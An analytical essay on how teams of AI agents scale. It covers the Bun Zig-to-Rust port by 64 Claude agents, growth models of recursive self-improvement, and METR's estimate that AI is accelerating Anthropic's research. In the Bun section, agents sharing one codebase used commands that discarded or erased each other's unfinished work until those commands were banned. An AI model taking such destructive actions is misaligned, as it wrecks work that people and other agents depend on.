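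Slower teams can also catch up when the largest team reaches the maximum score, or the limit of what the model can do, and stops improving. To measure speed, it is better to compare how long the teams take to reach a score that they all pass while still improving.

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents helps much more with solving problems faster than with solving harder ones. In what he considers the clearest experiments with larger teams, scores rose logarithmically or more slowly, so each tenfold increase in agents added the same number of points as the one before, or fewer.

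This is compatible with Ord's estimate, although the two may seem to conflict. Suppose a single agent gains 5 points each time it gets ten times as long to work. If λ is 0.5, 100 agents do as much in one hour as one agent does in ten, so they score 5 points more than one agent working for an hour. Ten thousand agents score 10 points more than that one agent. The speed-up follows a power law, but the score grows only logarithmically because each extra hour adds less than the one before. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that these returns may improve.

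In some exceptions, extra time hardly helps a single agent. On Wang and colleagues' network task, doubling a single agent's time from six to twelve hours raised its average by only 0.7 points. At that rate, it would need over nine more days to catch up with the average team of ten, and it would probably never do so. In one of Park and colleagues' puzzle games, a single agent fell far short of the teams even when it could take as many actions as a whole team.

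In these experiments, however, "one agent" means one continuous history. A developer could restart a stuck agent and keep the best result, and ten attempts in a row would be as good as ten at the same time. A single computer could also run a team by taking each member's turn in order and passing on the messages. This would be slow, but it would produce the same results if the task could wait. Running agents at the same time therefore only saves time. When a team achieves something that a single agent doesn't, the cause is the separate histories, the fresh starts or the shared findings.

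### The port of Bun

The port of Bun, the JavaScript tool mentioned earlier, is one of the best-documented examples of many agents finishing a large job quickly. Bun was written mainly in the language Zig until May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He supervised about 50 workflows, loops that give agents items from a list of jobs.

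Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and tried the method on three files. He started the translation of all 1,448 files only after these steps.

Within about two minutes, the agents, which shared one copy of the code, began using commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished changes. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner settled on four copies with 16 agents each and banned the harmful commands, along with any slow ones. The same agents became much more productive under the different rules, which is a small example of what Epoch AI means by parallelisation technology.

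The 64 agents worked in groups of four, so at most 16 pieces of code were in progress at a time. One agent in each group wrote the code. The other three were there to improve its quality, with two looking for faults and one applying the corrections. The reviewers had their own context windows and saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating Bun to Rust took about two days. Fixing the compiler errors, which Sumner puts at about 16,000, took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program work and pass its tests. In the first two days of testing on Bun's build servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Getting every test to pass on Linux took another day and a half.

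Amdahl's law applies here in a slightly different form. Even if the agents had translated the code instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days, a speedup of only 1.2 times. More agents might have shortened the testing too, but they all used the same machine. One slow search command could freeze its disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times during the tests.

The finished program passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms. The suite makes over a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it worked for both versions. Users later ran into 19 faults that the port had introduced, and Bun's developers have fixed them all. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his own computer.

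The port is therefore good evidence that one engineer with many agents can finish such a job in 11 days, but much weaker evidence of how much time the agents saved. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the port about 33 times as fast. But nobody ran the comparison, and he says that Bun would never have spent a year on it.

Even if the guess is right, the factor of 33 compares AI with three engineers. It doesn't show how much faster 64 agents were than one, because a single agent might also have beaten the engineers. The published token count allows a rough estimate. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which would take one agent 160 days at 50 tokens per second, or 80 days at 100. By this estimate, the 64 agents were about 7 to 15 times as fast as one. But it leaves out the time agents spend reading and running tests,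 and a single agent might have needed fewer tokens.

The job was also unusually well suited to agents because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Building a program from scratch is harder. Lin reports that an earlier team of Cursor's agents built a web browser this way, and that it worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

Similar claims have appeared since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester moved 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, which would have taken a team of engineers weeks. The human time is again an estimate. A useful control could repeat just part of a project. Sumner split the new code into about 100 separately compiled parts, so groups of one, four and sixteen agents could each port the same few parts with the same model and guide. The time each group needed to pass the same tests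 would give a λ for this kind of work.

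## Whether tools and teams speed up the growth of AI capability

When agents moved Bun to another programming language, the model they ran on stayed the same. But agents that do AI research can help build a better model, which can then do the next round of research. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. They use the term for anything from a chatbot helping human researchers to an AI system building its successor alone.

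A large gain on one task doesn't show that such a loop is speeding up. Suppose a new tool improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. If companies were already quadrupling their training compute every year, the tool would provide a one-time gain equal to about 14 months of that growth. Capability would grow faster only if such improvements kept coming more often than before.

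### Why some people expect a large effect

One argument is that cheap improvements add to the gains from training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included such gains in his forecast alongside larger training runs and better algorithms. He called them "unhobbling" because he thought crude ways of using models hid abilities they already had, and he expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that work like remote colleagues. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* gives a practical reason for the speed of this kind of progress. A model is one enormous file that takes a big project to update, but developers can improve the ordinary software around it a little at a time.

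The argument that tools and teams speed up capability growth depends on a steady supply of new improvements that the next model wouldn't have made unnecessary. It could also count the same gain twice, since METR's time horizons, for example, are already measured using agents with tools and a harness.

Other arguments start from the fact that anyone with enough chips can copy a model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. He expected copies to have an advantage over human organisations because they can share goals and memories. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Naam, emphasises AI's "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer".

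Even if a model is copied perfectly, its copies may not work together perfectly. They start with the same knowledge, but after an hour of separate work each has a history that the others haven't read. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel asks how large the penalty will be when several workers divide a task and none of them sees the whole context. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

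Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, while individual brains stayed much the same. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge outside any single head. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce debates between several viewpoints within one answer, and that this helps to explain their accuracy on hard problems.

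However, the history gives no rate of progress, and the people who benefited from language and writing had different experiences, while copies of one model have the same training. If a single model can already have the useful argument with itself, that is as good a reason to train better single models as to build teams. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026), who otherwise admires Evans, describes the coming breakthrough of collective superintelligence as an AI industry narrative that top scientific journals like to promote.

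The most direct argument is that agents will do AI research. According to Naam, a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought describes the equivalent of "millions of top-notch human researchers". Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, modelled a similar process in 2026. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board speaking for himself, said he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks there could be billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything soon afterwards.

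The argument depends on a comparison with mathematics that may not hold. Software can check a formal proof as soon as an agent has written it, but testing many ideas in AI research requires a training run, which takes time and chips.

### When the loop accelerates

Economists' models of research make the last argument precise. Let $A$ be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let $L$ be the research labour that goes into improving it. The growth rate of $A$ is then

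$$g=\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once $A$ has quadrupled.

While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Once agents do all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many agents, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Substituting this gives

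$$g=c'A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, every improvement raises the growth rate of $A$. If the two are equal, $A$ grows exponentially. If $\lambda$ is smaller, $A$ keeps growing but its growth rate falls, so complete automation is not enough to produce an explosion.

People assume very different values for $\lambda$. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour, with the software level fixed, makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Their $\lambda$ is therefore about 1.4 (since $2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$), so researchers become more productive as their number grows. Ord's estimate for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents is only 0.5 to 0.7.

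In this model, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect when $\beta$ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ord, lower value | 28 months |
| 0.7 | Ord, upper value | 16 months |
| 1 | Eth and Davidson's illustration | 7 months |
| 1.4 | Chan and colleagues' assumption | 2.3 months |

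With a $\lambda$ of 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, and with a $\lambda$ of 1.4, into less than three. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point, though it may still describe the early doublings. The $\beta$ of 0.8 is only an example. Progress would accelerate in all four rows if $\beta$ were 0.4, and in none of them if it were 1.5.

### Task speed and research progress

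Putting Ord's 0.5 to 0.7 into this equation doesn't settle the question, because his estimate describes how much sooner a team finishes a given task, while $\lambda$ describes how much faster software improves when the whole research effort grows.

Suppose a company with ten research projects gets ten times as many agents. If it puts them all on the existing projects and $\lambda$ for a team is 0.6, each project goes about four times as fast. If it starts 90 new projects instead, it could get ten times as many results, provided it has 90 more ideas worth testing and the results don't overlap. Research as a whole could therefore have a higher $\lambda$ than a team on one task. But its $\lambda$ could also be lower, because all the projects need chips for experiments and adding agents doesn't add chips.

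It also matters where $\beta$ comes from. A common approach is to infer it from history. If software efficiency grew at a steady rate $g_A$ while research labour grew at a rate $g_L$, the extra labour must have just made up for the increasing difficulty. That requires $\lambda g_L=\beta g_A$, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_L}.$$

Suppose efficiency doubled every 12 months and research labour every 18. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is then 1.5, so $\beta$ is 0.67 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.6. Progress accelerates in both cases, but more slowly in the second, where each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, compared with 79% in the first.

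A low $\lambda$ is therefore a reason to expect a weaker loop only if agents divide up research less well than people did in the past. Ord thinks agents and people do this about equally well. The ratio estimated from history could still be too high, because the computing power available for experiments was also growing and may have caused some of the progress that this calculation attributes to researchers.

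### Naam's case for weaker returns

Naam argued in an October 2026 post that the returns to extra agents may be worse than any of these exponents suggest. He points out that doubling the output takes four times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2, and 1,024 times with 0.1. The logarithmic returns he sees in experiments with larger teams are weaker still.

If progress depended on the logarithm of the number of agents, the loop would not accelerate for long. Suppose $A$ increases a hundredfold and so does the number of agents, from 1,000 to 100,000. The larger group contributes only 5/3 times as much as the smaller one. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, further progress has become ten times as hard, so the growth rate falls to a sixth of what it was. With a power law and a $\lambda$ of 0.7, the larger group would contribute 25 times as much and the growth rate would rise 2.5-fold.

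Naam also thinks parallel agents can help search through possible settings for an AI system but look much less useful for developing new concepts. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs to keep going. A month earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he had estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He calls this estimate tentative and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

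Naam's conclusion about speed is more convincing than his conclusion about the growth model. The evidence is mostly test scores, and a score can rise logarithmically even if the speed-up follows a power law, as the previous section showed. Tests also have a maximum score, while software efficiency has no such limit within the range these experiments cover. One of his charts extends the curves to a billion agents, 100,000 times as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

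Noah Smith, who published both posts on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He writes that the underlying models are improving so steadily that they may soon be superhuman in most respects, with or without large teams.

### How much research can happen at once

Trammell, who heads Epoch AI's economics work, finds it implausible that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if each one adds less than the last, as the usual growth models assume. A second identical factory doubles a company's output, but a second research team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can use the same idea once one team has found it.

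His example is a robot factory whose engineers want to make it more productive. However many engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and they probably need to do this several times. An accurate simulator would help because they could test many changes at once.

The simulator is an example of the parallelisation technology described in the previous section. If $P$ is the amount of research labour that this technology can use at a given time, the effective labour is

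$$L_{\text{eff}}=\min(L,P).$$

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If $P$ grows at least as fast as $L$, the usual conclusions hold. If $P$ grows more slowly than $L$ but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If $P$ grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

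The growth model has a version of this condition. Suppose $P$ is the limiting factor and grows as $A^{\varphi}$, with $\varphi$ below 1. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\varphi\lambda-\beta}$, so progress accelerates only if $\varphi\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With a $\lambda$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.8, growth would accelerate if $\varphi$ were 1 but slow if it were 0.7.

AI research has at least two limits of this kind. First, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make each run shorter. Second, agents have to choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

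Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion. Agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same context and read each other's code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects this to produce a large but one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Automation could also speed up research without more researchers, for example if each agent develops better judgement about which experiments to run. His main claim is that hardly anyone has studied how fast $P$ grows.

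### Whether the limits will loosen

One reply to Naam and Trammell is that companies have only recently begun to train agents to work together, so $\lambda$ may still rise. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would have to design organisations for agents as carefully as they would build a company. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes why he changed his mind and now regards organising work as another skill AI can learn. His view comes from using the products, and he doesn't measure how much joint training improves teams. Joint training should reduce duplicated work and bad messages, but it can't make a three-week training run finish in two weeks.

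AI research also produces intermediate results that agents can check, such as how well a small model predicts text after a change to its training. Park and colleagues found that teams helped most on long tasks with this kind of feedback, so Understanding AI suggests that teams of agents doing research may do better than Ord's range implies. This seems right for research that tries to improve a known measure, but it is less clear for research that first has to find a good question or decide what a result means. Naam points out that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested.

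A third reply is that the distinction between speed and capability matters less in AI research than elsewhere. When a team of agents runs experiments on how to train models, the next model gets smarter even though the agents themselves don't, because a method that would have been ready for the model after next can be ready for the next one. Brown, a multi-agent researcher at OpenAI, doesn't expect this to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold speed-up.

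By the power rule, working three times as fast takes nine times as much research labour if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and about five times as much if it is 0.7. A company with enough chips could probably add that many agents. But those chips also have to run the experiments, and Understanding AI notes that the agents must still wait for the experiments to finish.

### Evidence from OpenAI

Naam cites two figures from OpenAI that show how large the difference between activity and results can be. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be

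$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 124}\approx 0.1.$$

This would be a very low $\lambda$ if tokens measured research labour and experiments measured progress, but neither does. Newer models may write more tokens for the same work, and agents may have used the extra tokens to plan fewer and better experiments. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips OpenAI has for them. The comparison is strong evidence against using token counts to measure research, but much weaker evidence about what the tokens achieved.

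A large increase in one activity can have little effect on the total if other activities are a bottleneck. METR's Thomas Kwa, who tried to infer the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they write, considers the case where the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time coding and every result needs the same proportions of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and a strict bottleneck is the extreme case, since researchers can often replace some careful thought with more experiments.

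### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, from August to October, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

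The public evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

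According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow starting period would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. If this means 80% of the additional speed, AI use raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, and other causes brought it to 2. METR also considers total paces of 1.3 and 3 possible, in which case AI use would have raised the pace to about 1.2 or 2.6, respectively. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

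Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much.

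The result is still notable because METR reached a higher figure than Anthropic had published. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, before METR included newer unreleased models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

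Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The growth model shows why a doubled growth rate isn't enough to conclude this. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, a single threefold increase in effective research labour doubles the growth rate, even if $\beta$ is greater than $\lambda$ and progress later slows again. A growth rate that keeps rising after AI has taken over most of the work would be evidence of a self-accelerating loop. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which is some evidence against Trammell's limits applying soon. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this finding.

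### Self-reported productivity

Anthropic's employees estimate much larger gains from AI. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research labour had really increased twelvefold but only doubled the speed of progress, $\lambda$ would be about 0.28, before accounting for problems getting harder.

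METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Measured effects have been much smaller, at least with older tools. In METR's experiment with open-source developers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) reported a later experiment in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for some of the same developers and 4% less for new ones. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI. The experiment used tools from late 2025, so its results don't contradict what Anthropic's staff say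 about a far stronger model a year later.

### Separating tools and teams from better models

Even if METR's 80% figure is right, it covers every use of AI, from a single chatbot question to hundreds of agents running experiments. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not yet by working fully autonomously. Large unsupervised teams of agents are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the acceleration, although assisting people can also include many agents working under one person's supervision.

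In the polls, the reported productivity gain doubled within a few months, after employees moved from Claude Mythos 5 to a newer model. This suggests that the model itself may matter a great deal, but Anthropic may also have improved its harnesses and the way its agents work together during those months.

Similar doubts apply to faster progress in public models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations earlier in 2026. One is that models got larger. Claude Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Companies may also have found ways to train general skills that help on many agent benchmarks at once. Todd didn't think more productive researchers were the cause at that time. METR's report covers later and unreleased models, so Todd and METR could both be right about different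 periods.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and a fixed time to work on it. This would show when additional agents begin to duplicate work, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether that point moves. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of better models, researchers would also have to run an older and a newer model in the same harness, each alone and in teams, with equal budgets for tokens and for experiments. If most of the improvement came from switching to the newer model, teamwork would have contributed little to faster AI progress so far.
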